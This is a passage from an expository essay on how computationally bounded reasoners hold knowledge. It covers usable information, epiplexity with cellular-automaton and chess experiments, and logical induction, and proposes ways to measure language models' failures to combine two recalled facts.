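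Suppose four cities are equally likely, so that a predictor's surprise is 2 bits before it sees the question. If a predictor limited to one forward pass still performs at chance after seeing the question, its surprise stays at 2 bits, and the question contains no usable information for it. If it always gets the city right once it also sees "Hay", its surprise falls to zero, so writing the name has added 2 bits of usable information. If the predictor had instead given the right city a probability of 40% without the name, the question alone would have contained 0.68 usable bits. Usable information thus shows the contrast between limited and unlimited reasoners that Karpowicz's preservation theorem was meant to bring out.

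The value depends on the choice of V, which must include predictors that ignore X, so a single trained model is not a suitable family. But one can compare the probabilities the model gives to the right answer in the two conditions. Because the measure averages over many questions, it doesn't show whether the model can answer any particular one.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much an observer with limited computation can learn from a whole body of data. Their motivating example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, and they determine everything AlphaZero learned, apart from some random choices that a short program can also generate. By the usual measures, the trained network therefore contains almost no information beyond the rules and the algorithm, yet it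 holds megabytes of strategy that nobody could have seen just by reading the rules.

Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. They pick the program P* that minimises

(length of P) + (average surprise at X under P)

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to the observer.

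A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random, for example from 256 bits to a million. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the entropy of the output is close to its full length, so computation can increase entropy for such an observer. The proof assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The added information is useless to the observer, however, because the epiplexity of the output is close to zero.

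Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can also create structure. Each automaton is a row of 64 black or white cells, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour, so after 48 rounds the pattern has merely shifted along the row. The models learned this quickly, and both measures were low.
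- Under rule 30, the models made no progress. The entropy was as high as possible, and the epiplexity was negligible.
- Under rule 54, the models kept improving slowly as training went on, and the epiplexity was high.

All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. An observer with enough time could store just the rule, apply it 48 times and predict every row exactly. The data from rule 54 has structure only for observers who can't do this and have to learn regularities in the patterns instead.

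The order of the data can matter too, as in Stalnaker's example. In Shannon's theory, the total information is the same whether one predicts two primes and then their product, or the product and then the primes, but the second order is harder for an observer with limited computation. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. With a large enough training budget, putting the position first made the data harder to predict but also gave higher epiplexity, perhaps because the models had to learn more about how positions arise.

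Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run by adding up how far the loss at each step lies above the final loss. If the losses are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. A more rigorous method, which trains a second model on text generated by the first, is typically two to ten times slower. Both methods describe a body of data and a training budget. Researchers could use them to test whether text with written-out steps teaches a model more than text with only answers, but not to predict whether a model will join the two facts about Russ and Hay.

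### Betting on statements that nobody has proved

None of these models lets a reasoner form a reasonable opinion about a statement before working out whether it is true. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with logical induction. A logical inductor is a program that gives every statement of arithmetic a probability and revises these probabilities each day, while another program gradually lists theorems. We can treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The defining condition is that no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

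Suppose P and P→Q are priced at 90 cents each and Q at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share each of P and P→Q and buy one share of Q, netting $1.30. Whatever the truth values of P and Q, the trader then owes at most $1 after collecting any payout from Q, and so makes at least 30 cents. A profit is guaranteed unless Q costs at least 80 cents, which is also the minimum given by Adams's theorem on uncertain premises. If such gaps kept appearing, traders could profit from them indefinitely, so the inductor must learn to close them.

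The same condition produces sensible guesses. For a long series of statements that particular, very distant digits of π are 7, the right price is about 10 cents each if the digits look random to every fast method. If the inductor kept charging 5 cents, a trader could buy every share and gain 5 cents on average each time. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a fast program generates a series of theorems, the inductor comes to assign the nth one a probability close to 1 by day n, even when its proof is far too long to find by then. A logical inductor can therefore assign high probability to statements well beyond the depth it has reached by deduction.

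But the guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the condition, but it is far too slow to use, and its probabilities may be badly inconsistent on any given day. A logical inductor could fail to combine the facts about Russ and Hay today, as long as it eventually stopped making such mistakes. A language model whose training has finished doesn't revise its parameters from day to day, so the condition doesn't describe it.

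### Measuring the failure to join two facts

Algorithmic knowledge describes the test case best, as long as the local state includes the text written so far. Adding a limit on depth provides the explanation missing from the general framework. Usable information measures the size of the effect.

An experimenter could record the probability a model gives the right city in three conditions: when it answers at once, when it first writes the spouse's name, and when the prompt supplies the name. The average difference in surprise between the first and third conditions estimates how many bits of usable information the name provides. If the model does worse in the second condition than in the third, it is probably getting some of the names wrong. Repeating the test with longer chains would show the depth at which immediate answers fall to chance.

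The trader's bound is also useful here. In the test on favourite programming languages, Llama 3 8B could recall about 99% of the invented facts and 65% of the real ones, so it could recall both facts for at least 64% of the questions (99 + 65 − 100). It answered only about 20% correctly, so on at least 44% of the questions it failed to combine two facts it could recall. This calculation doesn't assume that failures to recall the two facts were independent.

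These measurements would show how often a model fails and how much writing helps, but they wouldn't show that a shortage of computation is the cause. In Zhang and colleagues' network, the layers that had to do the second lookup had never learned to do it for some of the facts, so extra layers of the same kind would not have helped. Models that limit only the amount of computation cannot represent this kind of failure, while algorithmic knowledge can do so only if somebody first works out which results each part of the network can use.
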